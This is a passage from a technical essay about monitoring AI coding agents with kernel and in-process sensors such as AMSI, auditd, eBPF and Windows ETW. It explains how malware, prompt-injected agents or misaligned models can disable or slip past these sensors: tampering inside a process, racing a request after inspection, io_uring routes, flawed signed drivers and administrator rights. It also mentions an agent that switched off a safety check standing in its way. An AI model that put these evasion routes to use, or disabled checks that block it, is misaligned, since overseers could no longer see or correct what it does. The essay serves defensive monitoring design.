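EDR makers also collect evidence in the kernel, where a script without administrator rights can't normally alter it. Microsoft explains that Windows can notify a kernel driver whenever a process starts or a program creates, changes or deletes a file. Windows can also load a security driver early in startup, before most malware can run.

A kernel sensor could therefore record the deletion of "shop-photos" even if the script had disabled AMSI. It wouldn't record the text of the script, so it can't fully replace the sensor inside PowerShell. Attackers have also found ways to use faulty drivers against kernel sensors.

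After the CrowdStrike crashes in 2024, Microsoft recommended keeping only a small sensor in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions. The rest of the product, including the part that reads updates, can run in ordinary processes that restart after a fault. In November 2026 Microsoft made its Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform lets security companies rely less on kernel components. Some security functions may therefore move back out of the kernel, and they will then need other protection against tampering.

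### Whether AMSI is a security boundary

Microsoft publishes criteria for deciding which weaknesses in Windows it will fix with a security update. A weakness normally has to be serious enough and has to defeat the purpose of either a security boundary or a security feature that Microsoft has committed to maintain. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between code and data with different levels of trust. The criteria treat the protections discussed here as follows:

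| Protection | Status in the criteria | Does Microsoft intend to fix weaknesses with an update? |
|---|---|---|
| Between a process without administrator rights and the kernel | Security boundary | Yes |
| Between one process and another | Security boundary | Yes |
| Between an administrator and the kernel | Explicitly not a boundary | No |
| Windows Defender Application Control | Security feature | Yes, unless the attack needs administrator rights |
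| Protected processes | Additional layer of defence | Not by default |
| AMSI | Not mentioned | No stated commitment |

Under the criteria, a component also isn't a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one, so AMSI isn't a boundary. The boundary between processes doesn't cover this case either, because it protects a process from outside interference and the script already runs inside the process. Someone who reports a new way to disable AMSI therefore can't count on a security update, though Microsoft may make exceptions or change a later version of Windows.

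Microsoft may still consider AMSI useful. Its criteria describe many protections that make attacks harder without stopping them completely, and it continues to improve many of these. But an organisation shouldn't rely on AMSI alone to contain hostile code that is already running.

### Whether AMSI failed

AMSI fails two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, because programs don't always invoke it and it isn't tamperproof. Its record suggests that tampering isn't very difficult, since malware by many authors has tampered with it. Once one attacker finds a method, others can easily reuse it until security products can detect it.

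But AMSI was never likely to meet that standard, and it let defenders read the code of scripts that ran from memory, which they had mostly been unable to do. Astle and Graeber call it "one of the most significant improvements in endpoint security optics".

AMSI also made attacks harder. An attacker has to get some code running before disabling it, and Microsoft intended AMSI to catch attacks at this stage. As text/plain points out, most methods of tampering require a computer that the attacker has already at least partly compromised. Tampering is then an extra step that may itself raise an alert. That so many attackers take this step also suggests that AMSI causes them trouble.

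I think AMSI gave useful information about code that hadn't yet tampered with it, but failed as a barrier against hostile code already running. It's harder to judge how much it helped, because attackers' efforts to disable it show that it hindered them, but not how many attacks it stopped or how often tampering went unnoticed.

### From malware to AI agents

An AI agent that can run arbitrary code could disable a sensor in that code's own process, just as malware can. Windows grants access according to the rights of the account and the process, whether the code comes from malware or a helpful agent, so both can reach the same memory and files if they run with the same rights. That ability does not by itself make sensors inside a process useless for monitoring agents.

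The argument doesn't apply equally to every sensor in an agent's setup, because the agent's code often runs in a different process from the harness:

| Sensor | Where it runs | Does the agent's code run in the same process? |
|---|---|---|
| AMSI component | PowerShell | Yes, if the agent runs a PowerShell script |
| Audit hook | Python | Yes, if the agent runs a Python script |
| EDR hook | Each program the product watches | Yes, if the agent's code runs in one of those programs |
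| Recording of tool calls | Harness | Usually not, because shell commands start separate processes |

A harness that records tool calls is therefore less exposed to a script than AMSI is. It still isn't safe from the agent, since its settings and logs may be files that the user's account can change. Li and colleagues tested one example, forged session entries.

The history of malware is a much weaker guide to what agents are likely to do. Malware authors have a reason to disable sensors, but most of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports involved no attempt to hide. If an agent deletes "shop-photos" with a PowerShell script because it mistakes the folder for a leftover, it has no reason to interfere with AMSI. Gaps in coverage are a bigger risk to the owner, for example if the agent deletes the folder with Python instead.

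The reports probably understate concealed harm, because people can report only what someone has noticed. An agent can also disable a sensor without wanting to hide anything. The agent in Anthropic's example switched off the safety check that stood in its way, and another agent might likewise switch off a security product that blocks its script, especially after a false alarm. It might even mention this in its final message, but the sensor would still have missed everything the agent did between the shutdown and that message.

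Prompt injection is much closer to malware. An attacker who controls what an agent reads may get it to run the attacker's code, which can then tamper with sensors in the same process. A misaligned model with a reason to avoid monitoring could also tamper with them, using new code that a signature-based scanner might not recognise.

Agents are harder to guard against than malware in one respect. AMSI is most likely to stop an attacker before they have code running on the computer, but an agent starts with the user's permission to run code. Its ordinary scripts will pass the scan because they aren't malicious. An attacker who takes control of the agent is therefore already past the stage at which AMSI works best.

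A sensor inside the process is useful for monitoring accidents and overeager behaviour, and its record will usually be intact. If the agent reads untrusted material, the owner also needs a record from outside the process. Running both kinds of sensor during ordinary work would help show how often agents disable or avoid them, since the owner could investigate each disagreement between the two records.

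## Recording system calls and kernel events: coverage, cost and lost records

The kernel can supply this outside record because every deletion request on the machine reaches it. Collecting the requests is harder, since a busy computer can make millions of system calls a second.

### The Linux audit subsystem

Linux has included a recorder, the audit subsystem, for about two decades. The kernel collects the records, and an ordinary program called auditd writes them to a log. An administrator writes rules to choose what is recorded. A rule can select particular system calls, users or programs, or a folder and everything beneath it, according to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that loads the rules. One rule could cover "shop-photos" and its three subfolders. The kernel saves the details of a system call when it begins and writes the record when it ends, so the record also shows whether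 the call succeeded.

Every system call rule adds overhead, because the kernel evaluates it each time any program on the machine makes a system call. Rules that watch files leave out read and write calls, which would overwhelm the log. Instead, the kernel checks how a program opened the file, which shows whether it asked to read or change it.

Records wait in a queue until auditd collects them. The queue holds 64 records by default, and Grubb warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that a burst of activity can overrun it. The 404 deletions in "shop-photos" could be such a burst. When the queue is full, the kernel by default waits up to 60 seconds for auditd to catch up. If the queue is still full after that, the kernel can be set to continue silently, print a warning or halt the machine. The default is to print a warning, though the manual page suggests that secure environments will probably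 want the machine to halt. The kernel also counts the records it discards, so an investigator can at least tell that the log has gaps.

In practice the waiting can slow programs severely. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (*eAudit*, 2024) had auditd record about 80 kinds of system call during two demanding tests. It lost no records, but a script that repeatedly started a small program took about five times as long as usual, and a simulation of a mail server's file activity took about eight times as long.

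### How an eBPF program works

An administrator can also load new code into the kernel. The older way is a kernel module, which can record almost anything but can also crash the machine. Each kernel release needs its own version of the module. An eBPF program gets much of the same access under tighter restrictions. Houssel and colleagues compared five ways of recording kernel activity on Linux, and eBPF was the only one they rated good for efficiency, visibility and safety.

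Suppose someone wants an eBPF program that records deletions. *eBPF Documentation* describes the steps:

1. The developer writes the program, usually in a restricted form of the language C, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, a compact set of generic instructions.
2. A process with special privileges asks the kernel to load the bytecode. By default, ordinary processes can't do this.
3. A part of the kernel called the verifier examines every path through the program. It rejects the program if it can't establish that the program will finish and will stay within the memory it may use.
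4. The kernel translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions, so that it runs about as fast as the rest of the kernel.
5. The loading process attaches the program to a hook, such as the start of the system call that deletes a file.
6. Whenever any process reaches that hook, the kernel runs the program, which copies details such as the process number and the file name into an area of shared memory.
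7. An ordinary program outside the kernel reads the shared memory and writes the log.

The eBPF verifier checks whether a program is safe to run, but not what it is for. A sensor that attaches to the wrong hook, or omits one of the system calls that delete files, would still pass.

Most records get lost between the last two steps. The shared memory is usually a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the kernel fills and reuses in a circle. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, an attempt to add a record fails immediately when no space is left. The watched program continues at full speed, but the record is lost. By default, the audit subsystem instead delays the program before it drops any records.

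### Kernel events on Windows

Windows notifies a security product's driver of a new process by calling a function that the driver has registered. Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine* explains that the call comes before any of the process's code runs, and that the driver can stop the process from starting. A driver can therefore use this mechanism to block new processes as well as record them.

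Windows also has a general logging system, Event Tracing for Windows. Microsoft's *Event Tracing for Windows (ETW)* describes its three components: providers produce events, controllers start and stop the recording, and consumers read the results. The kernel is one of the providers. Some EDR products are consumers, and Trail of Bits' *ETW internals for security research and forensics* (2023) gives the example of products that read a security channel called Threat Intelligence. Products that move their own code out of the kernel still need the kernel to report new processes and changed files.

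Event tracing keeps events in memory buffers, one for each processor, until it can write them to a file or pass them to a consumer. It can lose records for the same reason as eBPF. Microsoft's *Avoid Lost Events*, written for Windows 8, warns that some applications produce events faster than the system can log them, and that the incomplete data can lead to "erroneous conclusions". Microsoft's *Adjusting Buffer Settings for Event Tracing for Windows (ETW)* describes a Microsoft performance analyser that did not produce a report if kernel events were missing. A security product needs to keep reporting during an attack, but it could mark the period in which it lost events.

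### Choosing an attachment point

On Linux, the designer of a sensor has to decide where in the kernel to attach it. The main choices differ in what they reveal:

| Attachment point | What a sensor can record there | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| System call entry | What the program asked for | The result doesn't exist yet |
| System call exit | Whether the kernel did it | The details of the request have to come from the entry |
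| Start or end of a kernel function | Internal steps that no system call shows | Functions can change between kernel versions |
| LSM hook | The file, process or connection that a security check is about | Doesn't identify the system call that led to the check |

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a set of points where the kernel checks whether to allow an operation. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that programs attached at these points can refuse the operation as well as record it. The attached programs receive the request's details after the kernel has copied them, so the program that made the request can't easily change those details after the inspection.

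LSM hooks make it easier to cover every system call that can produce the same result. Linux has four system calls that can create a file, and Houssel and colleagues had to watch all four to record file creation at the system call level, but needed only one hook at the LSM level. Similarly, one system call removes a folder and two others can remove a file. A sensor that watched only one of these calls would miss programs that use another.

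LSM hooks don't cover everything either. Houssel and colleagues cite an analysis of Linux 4.3, released in 2015, which found that some ways of passing data between processes triggered no hook. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks. Sekar and colleagues avoided LSM hooks because some distributions, including Ubuntu, didn't enable eBPF programs on them, and an organisation may not want to run a specially built kernel on its important machines. They also point out that a mistake in an eBPF program on an LSM hook can do more damage, because the program can deny operations that the system needs.

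### Requested, allowed and completed

If a sandbox protects "shop-photos", the kernel refuses the deletion program's request to remove the first photograph. A sensor at the system call's entry still records the request, so an investigator could mistake the record for evidence of a deletion.

A sensor that also attaches to the call's exit can record the refusal. This adds overhead because the kernel has to run two programs for each call and the sensor has to match their results. *Agent-Warden* works this way, updating its history of a file only after the kernel reports that the operation succeeded.

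Houssel and colleagues used a method with less overhead. When several security modules check the same operation, the kernel calls them one after another and stops at the first one that denies the operation. They put their LSM program last, so it ran only for operations that every other module had allowed. This let them capture both the details of the request and the decision with a single attachment.

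An operation can pass the security checks and still fail. For example, a request to remove a folder may fail because the folder isn't empty. A sensor at the end of the chain also has no record of attempts that another module refused. That is an advantage when reconstructing how a file got its present contents, because refused attempts changed nothing. The owner of an AI agent would probably want a record of them as well. If an agent tried 20 times to delete something outside its project, its owner has good reason to look at what it was doing, even though it did no damage.

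### The cost of recording one kind of event

Houssel and colleagues measured how much processor time different kinds of eBPF program add. They used three workloads on a 24-core computer:

- Network: a web server accepted 50,000 connections.
- Files: a program wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB each.
- Processes: a script started the same small program 50,000 times.

They ran each workload ten times to warm up and ten more times to measure it, then compared the average processor time with that of the same workload without a sensor. All the eBPF programs recorded the same details and sent them to the same logger.

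The comparison at the system call level covered three types of program. A tracepoint program uses fixed markers that kernel developers placed in the code. A kprobe program can attach to almost any kernel function, but it interrupts the processor each time that function runs. A tracing program also attaches to functions, but it uses a direct call that avoids the interruption.

| Program and position | Network | Files | Processes |
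|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, system call entry | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| Tracepoint, system call entry | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| Kprobe, system call entry | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Tracing, LSM level, entry only | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| Tracing, LSM level, entry and exit | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| LSM program, including the decision | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

The type of program affected overhead much less than the kind of activity did. With an entry attachment alone, recording file creation added 7% to 9% overhead, while the other two workloads stayed below 2%. At the system call level, file creation had higher overhead partly because the same calls also open existing files. The workload reopened each file to read it, so the sensor had to examine 100,000 calls to find 50,000 creations. The LSM hook ran only for the creations.

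Once the sensor also had to determine whether the operation was allowed, the LSM program had the lowest overhead at its level because it needed no second attachment.

These percentages are lower than a working sensor's overhead would be on the same workloads, since each test recorded only one kind of event. A sensor that follows everything an agent does would have to record file openings, deletions, renamings, new processes and connections at the same time. But the workloads were much more intense than most agent sessions, in which the computer spends a lot of time waiting for the model, and this makes the percentages higher than they would be in normal use.

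### Recording only the agent

Most computers that run an agent also run many other programs, whose records are of little use to someone investigating the agent. If the agent runs in a container, an isolated environment that shares the machine's kernel, the sensor can use the container to separate the agent's events from the rest. The kernel can run the eBPF program only for processes in that container, the program can run for every process and discard events from outside it, or the logger can store everything to be sorted later.

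Houssel and colleagues compared these options by running two identical containers and tracing only one of them. For the LSM program, the extra processor time was as follows:

| Where the filtering happens | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program runs | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| Inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| After the program has run | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

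Early filtering reduced the overhead of recording processes by almost three-quarters compared with late filtering. It helped much less with files, where most of the overhead came from events the sensor was meant to record. Late filtering also doubled the number of stored records. Only LSM programs can filter before they run, and only on Linux 6.0 or later. Houssel and colleagues don't think this requirement will matter much, because long-term support for the last older kernels ends in December 2026.

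Early filtering has a drawback that the test didn't measure. If the agent gets a program outside its container to do something, the sensor doesn't run for that program, and nobody can recover the missing events later.

### Systems that lost most of their records

Houssel and colleagues also tested five complete systems for recording provenance, the history of where data came from and which processes changed it. Four (CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE) arrange this history as a graph linking processes to the files and connections they used. An investigator can use the graph to trace a damaged file back to the program that damaged it. The fifth, eAudit, writes a plain stream of system calls and leaves the graph to be built later.

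To measure losses, Houssel and colleagues picked one kind of event whose true number they knew and calculated

loss = (1 − records found ÷ events expected) × 100%.

The process workload, for example, creates 50,000 processes. A log that contains 5,000 of them has lost 90%.

The four systems that build graphs lost 90% to 100% of their records in most workloads. The exception was CamFlow, which lost no records in the process workload but 95% to 96% in the other two. It had the highest overhead, at 45% for files and 55% for the network. SPADE, which gets its records from auditd, lost 91% to 99%. eAudit lost no records in any workload, although it monitored 81 system calls, more than any other system. Its overhead was 12% for files and 5.9% for the network.

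SPADE's result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that auditd slows programs down but loses no records. The settings may explain the difference, since Houssel and colleagues kept each system's defaults, while Sekar and colleagues tried every relevant setting and used the best. SPADE might also lose records after auditd delivers them. In either case, an administrator who installs such a system without adjusting it could get a very incomplete log.

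Other systems have this problem too. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) had already found that inefficient logging caused recent audit systems to miss the vast majority of attack events.

### How eAudit avoids losses

Sekar and colleagues traced the losses to the handover between the kernel and the program that writes the log. On their 12-core computer, putting a record into the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the logging program took about 2.9. A sensor that does both for every system call can therefore handle roughly 270,000 calls a second, but one of their tests made 17 million a second.

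eAudit collects records in groups and wakes the logging program only after several groups. If a group contains *p* records and the program wakes after *w* groups, the average cost per record is

0.8 ÷ *p* + 2.9 ÷ (*p* × *w*) microseconds.

With eAudit's default values of 100 and 8, this comes to about 0.01 microseconds. eAudit also stores records compactly, averaging 17 bytes each in one test, compared with 175 for the popular tool sysdig and 850 for auditd. Without the grouping, eAudit lost more than half of its records in many of the heavier tests.

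Grouping keeps records in memory longer, where a crash or an intruder could destroy them. With *N* processor cores, up to (*N* + *w*) × *p* records may be waiting, or 2,000 on a 12-core machine. eAudit therefore gives each kind of system call a weight and sends a group early if it contains something important. It immediately sends the record of a new program starting. Deletions rank lower, so up to eight can accumulate before eAudit sends them. No record is supposed to wait in a group for more than about 16 milliseconds.

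### Why a low overhead can be misleading

A sensor that drops records can look more efficient than it is, because it avoids the work of processing them and writing them to disk. For example, if processing and storing every record would add 50% to a workload's processor time, a sensor that loses 90% of the records before this stage would add only about 5%.

Sekar and colleagues found a case of this. When they ran the mail server simulation at full speed, CamFlow slowed it by about as much as CamFlow's developers had reported, but CamFlow was dropping most of the events. In one full-speed test, CamFlow used half as much processor time as the simulation. In another test, with the simulation slowed until CamFlow lost less than 10% of its records, CamFlow used 3.6 times as much processor time as the simulation. The two tests used different computers, so the figures are only roughly comparable.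 Overhead figures should therefore be reported with the loss rate from the same run, because a tool can show low overhead while dropping most events.

Loss rates depend just as much on the workload. Sekar and colleagues chose tests that push the computer to its limits, partly because an attacker could create such a load on purpose. A coding agent that edits a few files and waits for the model produces far fewer events. Compiling the Linux kernel, one of their tests, is closer to such an agent's heaviest work. Sysdig kept almost all events in that test, because compiling involves a lot of computation and relatively few system calls. Tracee and Tetragon, two widely used monitoring tools, still lost a significant share.

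Complete records also take up a lot of space. Three minutes of the mail server simulation produced 9 GB of records with sysdig and 26 GB with auditd. Sekar and colleagues estimate that even a tenth of sysdig's rate would produce over 400 GB a day on each machine.

### Which tools would record the deleted photographs

A kernel sensor that monitors the system calls for deleting files, and keeps up with them, can record the deletion of "shop-photos" whether the agent used `rm`, a Python script or a program it had just compiled. The log can show each of the 404 removals, with the process responsible and the result. A rule that blocks `rm` would miss the script and the compiled program, and a Python audit hook would miss `rm` and the compiled program.

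Whether an actual product records the deletions depends on its configuration. Three open-source tools illustrate the range:

- Falco compares activity on servers and in containers with signatures of known attacks.
- Tracee comes with ready-made eBPF programs for particular security, network and system events.
- Tetragon lets administrators write policies about what to record or block, and turns them into eBPF programs.

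Houssel and colleagues list the system calls that attack signatures refer to in two of these tools, Falco and Tracee. Falco's signatures refer to 41 calls, including those that delete files and folders. Tracee's signatures refer to 19, none of which delete files or folders, though an administrator can have Tracee log other calls. Even with Falco, a signature written for attacks may not match an ordinary deletion by the user's own agent.

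*Agent-Warden*, which was designed for AI agents, tracks six operations: starting, copying and ending a process, and reading, writing and renaming a file. It added at most 3.5% to running times in its developers' tests. Judging by that list of operations, it could record that the agent started `rm` but not which photographs were deleted. Sekar and colleagues' eAudit does log deletion calls.

The log also depends on how the agent removes the folder. If the agent moves "shop-photos" elsewhere on the same disk, such as to a trash folder, the kernel can do this with a single rename, which a sensor that watches only deletions would not record. The owner would find the folder gone and no deletion in the log, although all 400 photographs would still exist.

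## How kernel sensors have been misled or switched off, and what was repaired

An owner can fix a sensor that misses renamed folders by having it watch more operations, but some failures of kernel sensors were harder to repair. Hostile programs could change a request after the sensor had read it, new kernel features gave programs ways to act that existing sensors didn't watch, and intruders with administrator rights shut sensors down.

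### Requests that change after inspection

When a program asks Linux to delete a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and the kernel copies the name from there. A sensor at the start of the system call reads the same address a moment earlier. This design assumes that both reads return the same name, but another thread sharing the program's memory can change the name between them. The sensor then logs the name of one file while the kernel deletes another.

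Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It does more harm to a gate than to a sensor, because the gate approves the harmless request it has read and the kernel carries out a different one. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, gave an early account of the problems with inspecting system calls, based on building his own sandbox several times. He warned that developers who overlooked these problems could build a tool that was easy to bypass.

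More than two decades later, Houssel and colleagues counted the system calls that take at least one argument from memory the program controls. They did this for Linux 6.14 and for the calls that two monitoring tools refer to in their attack signatures:

| Set of system calls | Total | Take an argument from the program's memory | File name or file handle | Network address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Linux 6.14 | 407 | 282 (69%) | 96 | 8 |
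| Falco's attack signatures | 41 | 30 (73%) | 20 | 5 |
| Tracee's attack signatures | 19 | 14 (74%) | 9 | 1 |

The table measures exposure, not how often anyone has exploited it. Most of the remaining arguments are blocks of data or options, which security tools rarely record. But investigators usually need file names and network addresses most, and Houssel and colleagues consider the exposed calls enough to hide major steps of an attack.

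An agent that deletes "shop-photos" by mistake is very unlikely to cause this kind of error, because ordinary programs have no reason to change a file name while the kernel is using it. The race matters when an agent runs hostile code, for example after a prompt injection.

The repair is to inspect the request later, at an LSM hook, where the sensor reads the same copy of the arguments that the kernel will use. eBPF programs that attach to system calls instead are still vulnerable, so using eBPF isn't enough to fix the problem.

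eAudit, which lost no records in the tests by Houssel and colleagues, attaches to system calls and so remains exposed. Its log can be complete and still contain a wrong file name.

### Whether LSM hooks cover every path

A sensor on LSM hooks, by contrast, misses any operation that the kernel performs without a security check. Linux 6.14 has fewer LSM hooks (265) than system calls (407), but one hook can serve several calls, so the difference alone doesn't show that checks are missing. Finding missing checks requires tracing the kernel's code paths and confirming that each relevant one reaches a hook.

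The analysis of Linux 4.3 that Houssel and colleagues cite did this by mapping the possible paths while compiling the kernel. It found hooks missing in some operations on pipes, which carry one program's output to another, and in some repeated messages over a network connection. Hooks were also missing where programs stop using a region of memory, including memory they share with other programs. Hooks have been added since then, but Houssel and colleagues still call the completeness of LSM coverage an open question.

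These gaps affect records of data moving between programs more than records of file changes, so they would probably not hide the deletion of "shop-photos". But if an agent read a password in one process and another process sent it out, the log might contain both events without the link between them.

### New routes to the same operation

A sensor that covers every path today may miss some after a kernel update. Linux has four system calls that can create a file, and the newest dates from 2020. A sensor with an older list of calls would keep working normally but miss any file that a program created through the new one.

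The best-known case is io_uring, a Linux feature added in 2019 that lets programs queue requests in memory they share with the kernel. A sensor that watches only the usual system calls can miss the resulting operations. Programs mainly use io_uring for speed, so an agent could leave a gap in the log just by running a program that uses it.

Some operators and distributors responded by switching io_uring off. Google disabled it on its production servers, chiefly because it had contained many exploitable flaws. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 ships with it off by default, and Docker, a widely used program for running containers, blocks it by default. Kernel developers added a setting that disables io_uring and extended the audit subsystem to record its operations.

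Switching it off closes the gap completely but removes a feature that some fast storage and network software relies on. Some eBPF sensors instead watch points deeper in the kernel, such as LSM hooks, where the old and new routes meet. This should also cover future routes better, provided kernel developers include the security check when they add them. Someone still has to test the sensor after each major kernel update, because an unmonitored route produces no error message.

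### Flawed drivers with valid signatures

Neither of these problems requires special rights to exploit. An intruder with administrator rights can attack more directly by stopping the security product. Windows makes this difficult by running the product's main service as a protected process, which even an administrator can't normally end. But an administrator can install drivers, which run in the kernel, where that protection doesn't apply.

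Windows normally accepts only drivers with a trusted signature. The signature shows who signed the driver and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the driver is free of flaws. Attackers therefore install a legitimate driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to act inside the kernel. From there they can end a security product's protected processes or cut off the notifications it depends on.

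ESET's *EDR killers explained*, published in March 2026, describes almost 90 tools that ransomware attackers were using to disable security products. Of these, 54 exploited a total of 35 flawed drivers. Another 15 were freely available programs, many made to remove deeply hidden malware, and seven were simple scripts.

The attackers in these cases usually want to encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment. Encrypting thousands of files quickly is hard to disguise, so they find it easier to disable the security product first. According to ESET, this also means they don't have to disguise each new version of the encryption program.

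### How often attackers disable security products

Cisco Talos (2025), the security research group of the network company Cisco, reported what happened to security products in the ransomware cases it handled in 2024:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Attackers disabled the product | 48% |
| Attackers tried and failed | 4% |
| Attackers did not try | 31% |
| Cisco Talos could not tell | 17% |

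About 12 in 13 attempts to disable a product succeeded where the outcome was known. That figure covers every method, not only flawed drivers, and Cisco Talos describes the targeted products as poorly configured. The success rate therefore doesn't show how well a properly protected kernel sensor would resist attack.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the practice has spread. *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (Poireault, 2026) relays a finding by the security company Halcyon that shutting down EDR before encryption, once a specialist skill, had become standard among leading ransomware groups. *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), a briefing from MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among US state and local governments, describes a tool found in attacks by at least eight groups. ESET and Halcyon sell protection against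 these attacks. They counted tools and described groups' habits, so their findings can't show whether the share of incidents has risen above the 48% of 2024.

### Blocking drivers

Microsoft maintains a blocklist of drivers with known flaws, which Windows 11 has applied by default since 2022. Security companies block such drivers too. A blocklist can stop an attack that depends on a listed driver but, like a denylist of commands, it misses anything not on the list. ESET notes that thousands of legitimate drivers have flaws, although attackers use only a small number of them. If one driver fails, the attacker can try another. ESET describes one group that brought several tools that use such drivers to each break-in, and sometimes dozens.

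A longer list also causes more disruption, because some organisations need the drivers on it. For example, a driver may run factory equipment that is hard to replace.

Stricter signature checks would help, but attackers have found weaknesses there too. In one case, they produced over 2,500 variants of a single driver, all with a valid signature. In early 2026, attackers used a driver whose certificate had expired and been revoked by its issuer. Petri's *Microsoft Announces New Capabilities to Make Windows More Secure and Resilient* (2025) reports that Microsoft was raising the certification requirements for signing new drivers. This should reduce the number of flawed drivers in future, but it won't affect old ones that still have a valid signature.

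ESET says that blocking an attacker's driver is necessary but happens late. By the time attackers try to install a driver, they usually have administrator rights and may be seconds away from encrypting the files, so ESET advises organisations to try to detect the intrusion earlier.

### Memory integrity

Windows can also protect the kernel with a feature called memory integrity, which allows only trusted code, including drivers, to run there. The component that checks this code sits in memory that virtualisation prevents the rest of the kernel from altering. Garfinkel and Rosenblum put their detector outside a virtual machine for a similar reason.

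According to Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* (2026), Windows updates began turning on memory integrity for more eligible devices in October 2026. The rollout is gradual and leaves the feature off where someone has explicitly disabled it. Microsoft first checks each device's hardware, compatibility and performance, so some older machines may never get it.

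Memory integrity makes it much harder for an attacker to run their own code in the kernel. It is less effective against a flawed driver with a valid signature, because that driver may be treated as trusted, so I would want both memory integrity and a driver blocklist on a machine that runs an agent.

### Alerts when a sensor falls silent

ESET describes a small but growing group of newer tools that don't touch the kernel. They cut the security product off from its central server or make the product hang. A kernel sensor might then keep collecting events that nobody receives, and blocking drivers from loading wouldn't help.

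The central server can detect this because it is on another machine and is supposed to receive regular reports. In *Ransomware Crews Switch Off Security Tools Before They Encrypt, Acronis Finds*, Hinton (2026) reports that the security company Acronis recommends monitoring independently for machines that stop reporting and watching for unexpected changes to logging and protected settings.

Silence alone is weak evidence of tampering, since a laptop also stops reporting when its owner closes the lid. Acronis therefore advises investigating when a sensor fails around the time of an administrator login, a new driver or a command from another machine. If an AI agent's harness keeps recording tool calls while the kernel sensor on the same machine reports nothing, the sensor has probably stopped, because the machine is still running.

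Such an alert doesn't recover the missing records, and it may come too late to prevent damage. In some attacks that Halcyon studied, less than an hour passed between the first break-in and the ransomware.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A kernel sensor can also do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed more than 8 million Windows devices, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services*. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand.

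SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributes the CrowdStrike crash to an improperly tested update and the scale of its effects to the use of kernel drivers. The same error in an ordinary program would have left the machine without its protection for a while, but people could have kept working.

The main drawback of a sensor in the kernel is that one faulty update can crash all of an organisation's machines at the same time. Most users will never experience such a crash. Percentages of processor time don't reflect this risk.

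Microsoft's first change, announced in late 2024, was to require makers of security products in its partner programme to release every update gradually, to one group of machines after another, and monitor for problems. A fault like CrowdStrike's should then show up in a small group of machines before the update reaches the rest. The requirement applies equally to products that run inside and outside the kernel.

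### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft also began building a way for security products to work without their own kernel code. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview in which antivirus and endpoint protection products could run in user mode, as ordinary applications do. Microsoft said the change would improve reliability and make recovery easier.

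The result is the Windows endpoint security platform, which Microsoft released in November 2026. Windows collects the events itself and passes them to the security product, which can block an action where appropriate. The first version covers areas such as files, processes and the registry, where Windows stores its settings. Windows can recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

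Microsoft published the security companies' plans for adopting it:

| Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon, Microsoft Defender (preview) | First quarter of 2027 |
| ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

Most of these products had therefore not yet adopted the platform in early December 2026. Companies that adopt it may also keep their own drivers. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection. Microsoft doesn't mention network connections in its description of the first version, so a product that monitors what an agent sends out may still need another source for that data.

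The platform could give someone monitoring an agent much of the information a kernel sensor collects, with less risk of a crash. The deletion of "shop-photos" would still pass through the kernel, and Windows could report it to the security product.

The platform doesn't stop attacks through flawed drivers, because an attacker inside the kernel can interfere with Windows' own code as well as a security company's. It may eventually reduce these attacks if security companies write fewer drivers, because attackers would have fewer to exploit. ESET's list of drivers that attackers have exploited to disable security software includes several from antivirus products.

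### Why administrator rights matter

The argument for putting sensors in the kernel depends on the watched program being unable to reach them. The ransomware cases are strong evidence that a program with administrator rights can reach them. They don't show that a program without those rights can, because the attackers who installed drivers had already obtained them.

Linux has a similar privilege boundary, which is partly why Houssel and colleagues rate kernel sensors as more robust than sensors in ordinary programs. Ordinary programs normally lack the privileges needed to load a kernel sensor, but a process with full administrator rights can also unload one or stop the program that writes its log.

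Many people start their agents from an account that can act as administrator. Installing software often requires this, so a user may allow it once and forget. An agent in a container may be an administrator only inside that container, in which case it normally can't load code into the shared kernel. Some containers run with extra privileges that remove this restriction.

If the agent that tidies "shop" runs under an ordinary account, it can delete "shop-photos", because the photographs belong to the user, but it can't normally stop a kernel sensor from recording the deletion. With administrator rights, it could delete the photographs and stop the recording, even without meaning any harm.

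Running an agent under an ordinary account doesn't fully protect the sensor. A kernel flaw may let a program gain administrator rights, so the owner also has to install kernel updates promptly. A program doesn't need those rights to change a request after the sensor has inspected it, so the owner also has to choose a sensor that reads the kernel's own copy of each request.

Acronis advises organisations to give AI agents narrowly limited identities and to enforce the limits outside the model, so that a changed prompt can't give an agent more authority. The agent could have its own account without administrator rights, and a person could handle the few installations that need them. This slows some tasks, but if the agent can switch off the kernel sensor, its owner bears the sensor's risk of crashes without getting the protection that justified it.

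## Linking kernel events to what the agent was asked to do

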